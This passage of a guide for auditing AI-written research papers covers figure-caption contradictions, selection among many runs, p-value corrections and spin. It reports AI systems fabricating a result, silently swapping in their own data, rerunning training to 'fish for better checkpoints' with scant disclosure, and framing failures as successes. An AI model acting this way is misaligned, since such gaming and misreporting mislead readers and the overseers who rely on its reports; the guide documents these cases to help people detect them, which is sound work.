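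A curve or a whole plot can also be left out by accident. The 2025 system prompts the model to put each plot in its own error handler so that one failure does not stop the rest, but this means a plot whose data file is missing may never appear. Running the script again and reading its error messages will show whether this happened.

Sometimes the text relies on a figure that the paper leaves out. As further support for its conclusion, the paper on mislabelled data cited reliability diagrams, which compare a network's confidence with how often it is right. The diagrams were "not shown due to space constraints", although this passage was in the appendix, where the workshop's page limit did not apply. The system had generated such diagrams during its experiments, so a checker with access to the files could have looked at them.

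### Captions and text that contradict the plot

The last check compares the plot with its caption and the text that discusses it. It works best if the checker covers the caption, writes down what the plot shows, including a few values read from the axes, and only then reads the caption and text.

The paper on mislabelled data would have failed this check several times. In the text, test accuracy with clean labels was about 85%, but the plot showed 75%. The text gave a calibration error (the gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy) of up to 0.35, but the plot showed 0.23 or 0.24. According to the text, this error grew with the share of wrong labels, but for one kind of mislabelling the curve fell again once that share passed 40%.

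Another figure in the paper was supposed to show whether two remedies reduced the calibration error. It showed only the accuracy of two types of network, without either remedy or any calibration results. The text still reported that one remedy, temperature scaling, had reduced the error slightly. Yamada and colleagues found that the system had written the code for temperature scaling but never used it, so the reported improvement was fabricated as well as missing from the figure.

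A paper can also reverse the trend in its figure. The pest paper stated that high learning rates (large steps in training) led to overfitting (doing well on training data but worse on new data). Yamada and colleagues thought the figure suggested that the low rates overfitted more. In the accepted paper, a network with an added attention mechanism reached 100% accuracy, far above the plain network, but the caption called the two similar. Yamada and colleagues suspected that the caption had followed the conclusion in the main text, which is plausible because the writing model works from other models' descriptions of the plots. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes papers from another system that also report findings not evident from their figures.

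Captions are a weak point in conference papers generally. *SciFigQual-Bench* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected human ratings of 6,308 figures from four leading computer science conferences. Agreement between figure and caption had the lowest average of the five qualities rated, at 7.42 out of 10, compared with 8.58 for layout.

### The figure-feedback loop in The AI Scientist-v2

The 2025 Sakana system tries to catch these faults by having a vision-language model look at the plots, which it does at two points:

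1. During the experiments, a script reads the saved results and draws plots, and the vision-language model inspects them. If it finds unclear labels, a missing legend or a misleading plot, the system marks that experiment as faulty. It saves the criticism for a later attempt at repair.
2. During writing, the system takes a screenshot of each figure and gives it to the vision-language model with the caption, the paper's abstract and the passages that mention the figure. The model describes the image, then reviews the image, the caption and those passages. It also looks for duplicate figures. The writing model receives the reviews and revises the paper.

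This loop can catch an unlabelled axis or an obvious mismatch with a caption, which the 2024 system could not do. But the review during writing does not include the data, so the vision-language model can check whether a plot is readable and fits the text, but not whether the bars have the right heights. The truncated chart of dataset A could easily pass, since it has clear labels and a caption that correctly reports an increase. A chart that showed the results for dataset B under the title "Dataset A" could also easily pass.

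A checker can recompute each mean and error bar from the saved result files and compare them with the numbers that the script gave to the plotting library. Matplotlib keeps those numbers after it draws a figure, so a short program can read the height of every bar and the points of every line. This comparison would expose undisclosed smoothing, a dropped run or a wrong error bar. The checker must also confirm that the result files belong to the right experiment, to rule out the kind of misattribution that *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes.

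Neither check can replace the other. Recomputing the values would not reveal that a caption calls a loss an accuracy. It would also miss a truncated axis, because the bars still have the correct values. However, automated systems seldom recompute the values. Ding and colleagues observe that the tools for validating generated charts check readability and plausibility but do not recalculate the values from the data.

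Another possible weakness of the loop is that the vision-language model receives the abstract along with the figure, so the paper's claims may influence how it judges the image. Deng and colleagues tested using one model call to describe the image, another to read the text, and then a third to compare them. Separating the calls reduced the average overrating from 0.102 to 0.072 for one model and from 0.022 to 0.012 for another. These small improvements suggest that the missing data are a bigger problem than the order in which the model receives the image and text.

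The loop missed all the faults described in the three Sakana papers. Its vision-language model was GPT-4o, which is now old. A newer model would probably misread fewer plots, but it still could not check a bar's height against data it never received.

### How well models find contradictions unaided

A reviewer without the result files can only compare a figure with the text. Several benchmarks test whether models can do this. *PRISMM-Bench* (Selch, Hou and colleagues, 2025) uses multiple-choice questions based on 384 inconsistencies that human reviewers had pointed out in 353 papers. The 21 models tested scored between 27.8% and 53.9%. *THEMIS* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses contradictions created by changing numbers in captions and related sentences, or by replacing words for a trend with their opposites. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, judged 60.67% of these cases correctly, but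 scored only 27.44 out of 100 at locating the wrong sentence.

Those tests tell the model where to look or that something may be wrong. A real reviewer starts with a whole paper and no such hint. *When Figures Disagree with Text* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, November 2026) tested six models under those conditions, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model reviewed 31 complete manuscripts from PRISMM-Bench, all with a known contradiction between a figure and the text. The manuscripts were not selected for being AI-written, so the study measures how well models review figures, not how often AI systems draw bad ones.

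In the open-ended part of the study, 60.6% of 1,445 reviews mentioned the flawed figure, but only 3.3% identified the contradiction. The reviews mentioned a neighbouring figure without a known flaw almost as often. A review that discusses a figure at length is therefore weak evidence that the model compared the figure with the text.

Zhang and colleagues then changed what the models received. In 20 of the manuscripts, the evidence for the contradiction was visible only in the figure, for example in the height of a bar or the route of an arrow. The table gives the share of reviews that identified the contradiction in those 20 and in all 31:

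| What the model received | 20 manuscripts with evidence only in the figure | All 31 manuscripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0% | 2.2% |
| Page images | 1.7% | 4.3% |
| Page images, with the flawed figure named | 15.8% | 20.4% |
| Page images, with the model choosing which figures to check | Not reported | 4.8% |

The zero in the first row comes from 120 reviews. This result is expected, but it matters in practice because some automated reviewers, including the one in the 2024 Sakana system, read only a paper's text.

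Naming the figure helped a lot, even though the prompt did not mention a flaw. Telling the models to look for contradictions without naming a figure gave 7.0%, not clearly better than the 4.3% for page images alone. In the last row, each model picked the three figures most central to the paper's claims and then checked them. The flawed figure was among the three only 34% of the time, so choosing by importance was a poor way to find errors. Zhang and colleagues did not test other ways of choosing.

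The percentages are probably too high. Two models, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.4 (one of the six reviewers), decided whether each review had identified the contradiction. When two of the researchers examined 19 of the accepted reviews from the open-ended part, both agreed with the decision in only 10. The comparison between conditions is more reliable than the individual numbers, provided the graders were equally lenient in each condition. Many of the contradictions may also differ from those in AI-written papers. In one, the caption described a photograph in a diagram as a text input, whereas an AI-written paper might misread an accuracy curve.

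Someone using a model to check a paper can reasonably supply page images and ask about each figure by name, one at a time. Even then, the models in this study missed about four out of five contradictions, so a clean report is only weak evidence that a paper has none.

### How common figure faults are

No published audit appears to give the rate at which AI-written papers mislabel their axes. Among the closest, *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes a check that compared a generated report's metrics with the source data, but checked only whether its figures were in suitable sections. In *Prompt-to-Paper* (2026), a human reviewer read five AI-written manuscripts and noted missing figures in two, but did not count errors in the axes. The three papers from the Sakana workshop experiment have 20 figures in total, which is too few to estimate a general rate, and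 the team had chosen each paper as the best of several attempts.

Auditors should count faults per figure as well as per paper, because systems differ greatly in how many figures they draw. *ScientistOne* (2026) compared 75 papers by five systems. One system averaged 4.3 figures per paper, while the Sakana system's 15 papers had none. A per-paper count would find no mislabelled axes in those 15 papers only because they contain no figures.

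## Finding out how many attempts lie behind a reported result

A paper with an accurate abstract and faithful figures can still mislead if its result was picked from many and the paper leaves out the others. In the invented paper, the 1.0-point gain on dataset A came from one of twenty variants, and a checker has to look for the other nineteen in the logs or ask for them.

### Why the best of many runs overstates a method

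Suppose that none of the twenty variants is really better than the baseline, and that their scores differ slightly from the baseline's only because of the random seed and other chance factors. If these differences follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a single variant has an expected gain of zero. The best of the twenty, however, has an expected gain of 0.93 points, close to the 1.0 in the invented paper.

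The general formula, for n independent attempts with standard deviation σ, is:

expected gain of the best = σ × c(n), where c(n) = ∫ n x φ(x) Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x. For the best attempt to land at x, one of the n attempts must land there and the other n − 1 must fall below it, so the integral multiplies the likelihoods of these two events. A good approximation is c(n) ≈ Φ⁻¹((n − 0.375)/(n + 0.25)), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability back to the corresponding x. In a spreadsheet, `=0.5*NORM.S.INV((20-0.375)/(20+0.25))` gives 0.93.

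| Attempts | Expected gain of the best (points) | Chance that the best gains at least 1.0 | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2% | 5% |
| 5 | 0.58 | 11% | 23% |
| 10 | 0.77 | 21% | 40% |
| 20 | 0.93 | 37% | 64% |
| 50 | 1.12 | 68% | 92% |

The last column concerns significance tests. When there is no real effect, a test at the 5% level gives a false positive one time in twenty. The chance that n independent tests all avoid a false positive is 0.95ⁿ, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or 64% for twenty tests. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so it works only if that number is right. With twenty tests, each p-value must fall below 0.0025, which keeps the overall chance of a false positive to 5% at most.

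The expected gain grows slowly with the number of attempts. Going from twenty to fifty adds only 0.19 points, so a rough count is enough for a useful estimate. The spread matters more: if it were 0.8 points, as assumed earlier for variation between seeds, the expected gain from the best of twenty would be 1.5 points, more than the invented paper reported.

In practice, variants usually share code and test examples, so their scores tend to rise and fall together, and the best of twenty is less extreme than the formula predicts. Variants may also differ in quality, in which case searching does find a better method, but the reported gain is still too large. If luck and real differences between variants each had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of twenty would show an expected gain of 1.3 points, but only half of that would be real.

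Rerunning the winning variant with new seeds helps check whether its gain was luck, if the average excludes the original run. With that run included, one lucky gain of 0.93 and three new runs with an average gain of zero would still give a mean gain of 0.23. New seeds also can't remove luck that comes from the test set. A variant that won because it happened to suit those particular examples would keep winning on them with any seed.

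### What to ask for

A checker needs four things, which someone running an AI scientist system should be able to supply from its files:

1. The number of attempts. This includes every variant, seed, dataset, metric and saved version of the network that could have supplied the reported result, along with abandoned ideas and restarts by a person. The count should come from the logs, because the model that wrote the paper may have seen only a summary.
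2. The selection rule. Which score decided the winner, on which portion of the data, and did anyone fix the rule before seeing results? Choosing by test score turns the test set into a second validation set.
3. All the results, including failures. A run that crashed after training may have a score that nobody wrote down.
4. A fresh test. Someone runs the chosen method on examples that played no part in the selection, and reports the result whatever it is.

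Even without a fresh test, the full set of results shows whether the best one stands out. If the twenty gains in the invented paper averaged zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, luck alone would produce a best gain of about 1.0. A best gain of 2.5 against the same spread would be five standard deviations above the average, which is hard to explain by luck.

The invented paper may also contain an unintended fresh test. If the system chose its variant only by the score on dataset A, the results on B and C did not affect the choice. The variant lost 0.1 points on one and 1.1 on the other, so the gain on A did not carry over.

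### How two early systems selected their results

Luo and colleagues tested for several kinds of selection in Agent Laboratory and the 2025 Sakana system. Their percentages apply to old models, but their experiments are a good template for testing a newer system.

The researchers invented a task called Symbolic Pattern Reasoning, because a language model might remember published results on a familiar benchmark. Each example is a row of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule accepts or rejects the row based on several conditions, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red". Because the researchers controlled the rules, the data and the difficulty, they knew what an honest result could look like.

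The first experiment tested how the systems choose datasets. Luo and colleagues built twenty datasets, from very easy to very hard, gave them random five-letter names, shuffled their order and told each system to choose four. In one condition, the prompt also listed a supposed best earlier score for each dataset, with higher scores on easier datasets. The Sakana system wrote 1,000 research ideas in each condition, about a third of which named their datasets. The share of its choices that came from the easiest of five difficulty levels rose from 18.0% without the scores, close to the 20% expected from random choice, to 47.1% with them.

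The system chose the datasets before it ran any experiment, so it was not picking those on which its own method had done well. It may have taken a high earlier score as a sign of a well-established benchmark. Whatever the reason, the paper would test its method mostly on easy data, and readers would not know that harder datasets were available.

Agent Laboratory instead took the first four datasets on the list in 82.4% of the 945 runs that chose datasets, and removing the earlier scores barely changed this. Because the order was random, this did not favour easy datasets. In real use, though, a person writes the list, and its order could easily decide what the paper tests.

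A second experiment exposed the undisclosed subsets and synthetic data mentioned earlier. Luo and colleagues randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so even a perfect method should score only about 80% or 70%. They ran each system twenty times. In four runs, the Sakana system reported accuracies between 97% and 100%. It had replaced the supplied data with a subsample or a dataset of its own, and had not trained on the test data. Agent Laboratory exceeded the limit once, scoring 71% instead of 70% after using only part of the benchmark. On a small test set, a one-point difference could easily be due to chance. In another run, Agent Laboratory generated its own data and logged faster prototyping as a reason. Neither paper disclosed the change.

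The planted-limit check requires no access to the system's reasoning. Anyone with a private dataset can corrupt a known share of the labels, which limits the score a system can honestly reach, and see whether the system reports a higher one.

Luo and colleagues also tested whether systems chose metrics that made their results look better. They defined two equally reasonable measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to rows with many shapes and the other to rows with many colours. They then corrupted the test labels so that one measure gave a lower score. A system that chose metrics this way would report only the higher score.

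Neither system did this consistently. When the shape measure came first in the prompt, Agent Laboratory reported it alone in all 20 runs, including the 10 in which the colour measure gave the better result. When the colour measure came first, it reported both in 17 of 20. The Sakana system reported both in 22 of its 40 runs, but in 16 it used neither, reporting something else such as training loss. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse. An arbitrary choice of metric can still mislead, so a checker should compare the metrics in a paper with those in the original instructions.

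Luo and colleagues found that both systems favoured candidates with good test scores by running an experiment on the step that picks a winner. They took twenty research projects and chose five candidate experiments from each that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then made a second version of each set with only the test scores reversed, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score, and vice versa. Each system chose from each version of each set ten times, making 200 choices per condition.

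| Candidate's rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | Sakana system, original scores | Sakana system, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

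Reversing the test scores changed which candidates the systems chose, so the systems were using the scores. The Sakana system went from never choosing the fifth candidate to choosing it about half the time. Agent Laboratory moved in the same direction but less sharply.

A real search would rarely produce a candidate with the best validation score and the worst test score, so we cannot use the experiment to estimate how many points this selection adds to a typical paper's reported score. The best-of-many formula can give a rough estimate from the number of candidates and the noise in their test scores.

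Luo and colleagues also tested whether Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 Google model, could detect these four faults: unsuitable benchmarks, leaked test data, misused metrics and selection by test score. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. The model was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% when also given the logs and code.

With the logs, the checker caught 67% of the projects that selected by test score, up from 32%. This makes sense because the unsuccessful candidates appear in the logs and usually nowhere else. But the checker was still unreliable, wrongly flagging 30% of the sound projects across all four faults. Luo and colleagues inserted some of the faults by hand, and those may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. A flag from such a checker is a good reason to open the logs, but a person should confirm the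 fault before rejecting a paper over it.

### Reruns that a write-up barely mentioned

Much newer models select results too, sometimes while noting the problem in their working notes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI of whether an AI agent can invent a machine learning technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the agent has never seen. The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time to develop a technique that would beat a strong baseline.

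Both struggled, then repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation could make a useless method look better. Their transcripts show they recognised this would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved states of the network during training). According to *Beyond fabrication*, the agents submitted the best result for each dataset. Each number in a table could therefore come from a different lucky run, and there may be no single network that achieved them all.

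Fable 5's write-up included only a passing mention of the reruns, and only for some of the metrics. Sol's included none. Both write-ups described their techniques in detail without making clear that the techniques had little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing methods they drew on.

Little improvement remained after correction. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline, but it also made training much slower. The figure dropped to 15% when Epoch AI compared scores at similar training times and counted only the part of the method that fell within the rules. Because this drop reflects both adjustments, it does not measure the effect of the reruns alone. Fable 5's technique gave no improvement.

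Owen and Bye think the behaviour was probably reward hacking, meaning that the agents pursued the score instead of the goal behind it. They leave open how far it was intentional, which a checker doesn't need to settle. As Fable 5's write-up shows, a passing mention of reruns is not adequate disclosure. Readers need to know how many reruns there were, which reported numbers they affected, and what the average was.

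### Many analyses of one dataset

The same problem arises when a system only analyses existing data. It still has to decide which people to include, which variables to adjust for and which statistical model to fit. Each combination of choices is another attempt, and it takes far less computing than training a network. Statisticians call this the garden of forking paths.

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) tested how much these choices could change the results AI agents reach from the same starting point. It used four disputed questions: whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question, twenty agents received a short paragraph stating one belief and twenty received one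 stating the opposing belief. All forty had the same data and the same instruction to analyse it rigorously, and nobody told them to reach a particular result.

The agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the hundred for its report. On immigration, agents given a pro-immigration belief tended to report that immigration raised support for welfare, and those given the opposite belief tended to report that it lowered support. The gap between the two groups' average estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views in an earlier study of the same data.

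To test whether real patterns in the data were causing the disagreement, Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures to remove any connection to attitudes. The two groups still reached opposing conclusions, though the gap was smaller (0.008 compared with 0.020), so analytical choices alone could produce a disagreement.

The logs show that the two groups had almost identical results in the first round. A gap opened as each agent used its earlier results to decide what to try next, and it widened when the agents chose which model to report. For instance, two agents found a similar small negative association between immigration and support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent treated it as evidence for its view, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted the result and adjusted for them. The adjustment was reasonable, but the anti-immigration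 agent had no reason to try it because it already had the result it expected.

Reviewing the reports revealed little, because a reviewer who sees one defensible analysis cannot tell whether ninety-nine others preceded it. An AI reviewer passed 137 of 160 reports (86%) as free of major methodological errors, and the main comparisons between groups used only those reports. Three reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field then judged each of forty reports. A majority passed 31 of them (78%), though the reviewers disagreed fairly often. A pass meant that the choices looked defensible, but it did not rule out a programming error, because these reviewers saw a structured summary of each analysis instead of its code.

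Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. A person who wanted a particular answer could run dozens of analyses in an afternoon and publish the one that best supported it. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) reports that the latest generation of models appears to resist steering by stated beliefs. That would reduce one source of selection, but an agent with no assigned belief can still select results that look significant.

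### The m-value: comparing a result with other possible analyses

Miao and colleagues propose measuring how unusual a reported result is among all the analyses that someone could reasonably have done. They call this measure the m-value, short for multiverse value, and estimate it with a procedure called the Agentic Bootstrap:

1. Give the same data and question to many AI agents, using prompts that encourage different approaches.
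2. Record every plausible analysis they try, including those they do not report.
3. Collect the estimates from these analyses into one distribution.
4. Find the share of estimates at least as high as the reported one, and the share at least as low.
5. Double the smaller share. The result is the m-value.

Suppose the agents tried 1,000 plausible analyses and 12 gave an estimate at least as high as the published one. The smaller share is 1.2%, and doubling it gives an m-value of 0.024. Fewer than 3% of the analyses are as extreme as the published one in either direction, which is a reason to ask why the author chose it.

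A p-value is the probability that new data, analysed the same way, would give a result at least as extreme if there were no effect. An m-value instead keeps the data fixed and varies the analysis. When Miao and colleagues applied it to the human study of immigration, 13.5% of the reported analyses had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the roughly 5% expected if the researchers had picked at random from the same range of analyses.

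The main weakness of the m-value is that it depends on which analyses go into the comparison. Gunsilius and colleagues give the example of adding agents with extreme anti-immigration views, whose estimates would shift the distribution. A result that had looked unusual might then look ordinary, even though neither the data nor the published analysis had changed. Miao and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. Anyone reporting an m-value should therefore also publish the prompts and the recorded analyses.

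An unusual analysis can also be the best one. If 990 analyses ignored an important source of bias and ten corrected for it, the ten would have low m-values. A result with a high m-value can still be wrong, since most of the analyses could share the same mistake. The m-value is most useful for identifying results whose analysis choices need a closer look.

### Correcting a p-value by replaying the agent

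Gunsilius and colleagues instead study how much an agent's habit of choosing favourable results distorts its p-value. They first demonstrated the problem on simulated data in which every true effect was zero. When asked for "one compelling, defensible finding", Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 88% of the time. Rates across the four agents tested ranged from 54% to 98%. A valid test at the 5% level should give a significant result about 5% of the time.

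By the formula for false positives, a researcher who ran independent tests and reported any success would need about 15 tests to reach a false-positive rate of 54% and about 41 to reach 88%. The prompt invited the agents to search for something impressive, so a narrower request would probably produce fewer false findings.

Even a mild preference for low p-values makes false positives more common. In one of the paper's examples, an agent chooses between two analyses and picks the first with probability 1 − p, where p is the first analysis's p-value. When there is no effect, the first analysis is significant at the 5% level in 9.75% of the cases where the agent reports it, nearly twice the proper rate. An agent can cause this without trying to cheat, just by looking at the data before deciding what to report.

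An agent has one advantage over a human researcher here, which is that someone can reset it and run it again without any memory of the first attempt. The correction uses this as follows:

1. The agent analyses the full dataset and reports one analysis with a p-value, called u. It also saves the code for that analysis.
2. The checker draws many smaller random samples from the dataset. No observation appears twice in a sample, because an agent might notice duplicates and change its behaviour.
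3. The checker runs the saved code on each sample and sorts the samples into two groups. In the favourable group, the original analysis gives a p-value of u or less. In the other group, it gives a larger one.
4. The checker starts a fresh agent on samples from each group, with the original prompt. Each agent does its own analysis and states its statistical model and the hypothesis it tested.
5. Only then does the agent see a description of the original analysis and judge whether its own is the same.
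6. The checker calculates how often the agents chose the original analysis in the favourable group (a₁) and in the other group (a₀), and puts both into this formula:

corrected p = u × a₁ / (u × a₁ + (1 − u) × a₀)

Suppose an agent reports a p-value of 0.03. When replayed, it chooses the same analysis for 60% of the samples in which that analysis gives a p-value of 0.03 or less, and for 20% of the others. In 1,000 datasets with no real effect, a valid test would give a p-value that small in 30. The agent would report the analysis for 18 of those 30 and for 194 of the other 970, making 212 reports in total. The p-value would be 0.03 or less in 18 of the 212 reports, or 8.5%, so the corrected p-value is 0.085, which is no longer significant at the 5% level.

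If the agent chooses the analysis equally often in both groups, the p-value stays at 0.03. If it never chooses the analysis in the less favourable group, the corrected value is 1, because the agent then reports the analysis only when its p-value is 0.03 or lower.

In simulations, the correction brought the rate of false findings close to 5%. Gunsilius and colleagues also tried it on data from published studies, where models behaved differently. With data from a well-known study of the minimum wage, GPT-6.1 Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept to the same analysis throughout. With the immigration data, GPT-6 Luna explicitly tried to restrain its own search, but it still chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. A paper's statement that the system avoided searching for significance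 is therefore only weak evidence that no such search took place.

Some agents tried to correct their p-values for the number of tests, much as the Bonferroni correction does. Gunsilius and colleagues found that this did not solve the problem, because the agents had also used the data to decide which tests to count. For example, an agent might look at forty relationships, formally test the five most promising and correct for only five tests.

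The replay method has demanding requirements. The agent must choose the original analysis often enough for the checker to estimate the two rates, which may not happen with a prompt as open as "find me something interesting". Its preferences must be similar on the smaller samples and the full dataset. The observations, or groups of them such as all the records from one school, must be independent of each other, so the current method does not suit time series. The agent must also implement its analysis correctly and describe it accurately, an assumption Gunsilius and colleagues call "trust your agent". This assumption is hard to justify when the agent's paper is under suspicion. They recommend having a stronger model check the matches when the original agent is weak.

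Replay can also take too long. Running the saved code is quick, but each replay repeats the agent's whole search, which in some experiments took up to 157,000 times as long as the final analysis. For a machine learning paper like the invented one, it would usually be simpler to collect new test examples and run the chosen variant once. Replay is more attractive when new data are impossible to get, as with a historical survey.

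The correction also covers only the agent's choices. If a person tries ten prompts and publishes the answer they like best, replaying that prompt will not reveal the other nine. The count of attempts has to include all ten, and a checker will find the others only if the person kept a record of every session.

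## Reading negative results and the way they are framed

A system can disclose every attempt it made and still describe a bad result as a good one. The 2024 Sakana system did this in its paper on the two-branch denoising network, which included the results of all its experiments. For the Moons dataset, the paper reported a "3.3% improvement (from 0.090 to 0.093)". The figures are KL divergences, for which lower is better. One formula gives the change on Moons and on Dino, a dataset in the shape of a dinosaur:

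change = (new − old) / old

Moons: (0.093 − 0.090) / 0.090 = +3.3%

Dino: (0.862 − 0.989) / 0.989 = −12.8%

The paper dropped both signs and called the rise an improvement. Rounding can't explain the mistake, because figures given to three decimal places allow a rise of 2.2% to 4.5% but not a fall. Lu and colleagues found that the paper's main results matched the logs exactly, so checking the numbers alone would have missed the problem.

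### A worse number called an improvement

To test for this form of spin, the checker writes "higher is better" or "lower is better" beside each measure before reading the text. The checker then works out the sign of each change from the table and compares it with the verbs the paper uses to describe it.

A ratio can mislead even when the score did improve. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, audited 800 runs by AI research agents. In one run, the agent added a signal-processing step to an object detector. The detector's mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1, rose from 0.015 to 0.150, and the agent reported a "9.8× improvement". According to Fei and colleagues, a usable detector scores well above 0.5, so both versions had failed. The agent acknowledged that the absolute scores were low but wrote that the relative comparison was the robust finding.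 A fair sentence would give both scores and the score a usable detector needs.

### A switch to a secondary measure

Researchers usually choose in advance the measure that will answer their main question, called the primary outcome in medicine. If the result on that measure is disappointing, a paper can lead with a different one. Suppose the invented classification method also trained 4% faster than the baseline. An abstract that opened with the speed and reported accuracy only in the table would be true, but it would hide the answer to the study's main question. Secondary measures and subgroups can suggest new ideas, but *Misleading Reporting (Spin) in Noninferiority Randomized Clinical Trials in Oncology* advises readers to treat such results as exploratory.

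To test for a switch, a checker finds the measure named in the earliest saved plan, looks up its result, and sees where that result appears in the abstract. In an AI scientist system, the plan is usually the idea file.

The logs can also show when a measure changed. One agent in the 800 runs simulated people and AI processing archives together, and the result contradicted its hypothesis. The agent then decided that its measure was flawed because the measure favoured AI alone merely for being 8.5 times faster, so it started a second simulation with a new measure. The run ended before the agent delivered anything. The objection may well have been sound, but the agent raised it only after seeing the unfavourable result. A fair report would have given the results on both measures.

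### A failure renamed as an insight

Another agent rebuilt a published method for estimating the time on the body's internal clock from gene activity, and tested it on simulated data. The rebuilt version returned about 11.5 hours for every sample. An answer counted as correct if it fell within two hours of the true time, so a constant answer would be right for 4 hours out of 24, or 16.7%, which is what the rebuilt version scored. The agent concluded that the original method "exploits non-linear and non-sinusoidal features in biological expression data", and did not suspect its own code.

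An agent studying ageing batteries reported that one kind of electrode damage was "essentially undetectable" from voltage, because it would not show until it reached 122%. This contradicted a published study that had detected the damage. The agent called the contradiction a critical finding, but Fei and colleagues traced it to a tenfold error in units.

A checker should ask whether a bug would produce the same negative result, then run the code on a case with a known answer. If the rebuilt clock method also fails on data where the original works, the experiment provides no evidence about biology. The checker should also be suspicious of scores exactly at chance, identical outputs for different inputs, impossible quantities and contradictions of well-established results.

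### A missed goal placed among the limitations

Sometimes a paper reports a failure only where few readers will see it. One agent studied whether a small, interpretable model could forecast a building's heating and cooling load as well as a deep network. The agent opened its abstract with the result that the small model's error was 22.4% lower than the network's. But the network explained less than 8% of the variation in the data, although the agent noted that over 60% was typical. In the peer-review section at the end of its report, the agent wrote that the network baseline was "almost certainly broken" and the headline finding "therefore uninterpretable". It left the abstract unchanged, although retraining the network or adding a simple forecast as a second baseline would have taken little work.

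A checker can test whether a limitation undermines a claim by putting the two in one sentence. "Our model beat the network by 22.4%, and the network was almost certainly broken" is not a finding, so the claim has to be removed from the abstract. If the limitation only narrows the claim, as "on one dataset" does, the abstract should include both.

### Spin by human authors

Medical researchers have studied spin in human writing for years. In a 2010 *JAMA* paper, Isabelle Boutron and colleagues examined 72 randomised trials published in December 2006 whose primary outcomes showed no statistically significant difference. They found spin in 13 of the titles (18%). *“Spin” in wound care research* reports that they also found it in 49 of the abstracts (68%) and 44 of the main texts (61%). According to *Deficient Reporting and Interpretation of Non-Inferiority Randomized Clinical Trials in HIV Patients*,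 33% of the abstracts had a high level of spin in their conclusions.

Boutron's definition of spin covers careless wording as well as deliberate deception. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* sets out her classification, which includes changing the objective, emphasising another significant result, and calling two treatments equivalent because the difference between them was not significant. It also includes comparing patients with their own earlier condition instead of with the control group. In machine learning, the equivalent would be comparing a tuned network with its untuned version and leaving out the baseline.

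A later study, *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry*, found spin in 40 of 51 abstracts with a non-significant primary outcome. The spin appeared in the conclusions of 39 abstracts but in the results of only 23, so comparing an abstract's last sentence with its results is a quick and useful check.

These rates show that spin is common among people too, but we cannot tell from them whether AI systems are better or worse. A fair comparison would need AI-written papers with null main results and judges who use the same definition of spin.

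### A negative result that passed review

The 2025 Sakana system's paper that passed workshop review openly reported that a penalty meant to help a network combine familiar parts in new ways brought no significant improvement. According to the abstract, longer arithmetic expressions were harder with or without the penalty. The abstract's conclusion that such penalties "may not be sufficient" is suitably cautious.

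The annotations by Yamada and colleagues show that a paper reporting a negative result can still misreport its evidence. The paper described its test set as expressions "not seen during training", despite the 57% overlap with the training set. This weakens the null result, because a test that largely repeats the training data is a poor measure of how a network handles new combinations. The penalty could have helped with the new expressions without changing the overall score much.

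Two of the paper's other errors made its results look more negative than they were. It dismissed the attention network's 100% accuracy. It also stated that larger input embeddings did not consistently help the network, and concluded that capacity was not the bottleneck. Yamada and colleagues instead read the plot as showing that accuracy rose with embedding size and then levelled off. Both errors fitted the paper's overall account that nothing worked. The attention result was less impressive than it looked, since further tests by the Sakana team found that accuracy fell sharply on harder expressions, but the paper did not include those tests.

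The annotations also list settings that did not match the code. For example, the paper reported penalty weights of 0.3 and 0.7, but the code used 0.01.

The referees scored the paper 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, placing it in roughly the top 45% of 43 submissions. An honest negative result can pass review despite such errors for several reasons. Its main claim is modest, so the figures can support it. This workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", had asked for negative results, and the referees praised the paper for explaining one clearly. The manuscript they judged gave no sign of the overlap. Workshops also typically accept 60 to 80% of submissions, compared with 20 to 30% at the main conferences. The Sakana team's own review rated the paper 5 out of 10 for a workshop and 4 for a conference.

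### Two agents that gave up their positive claims

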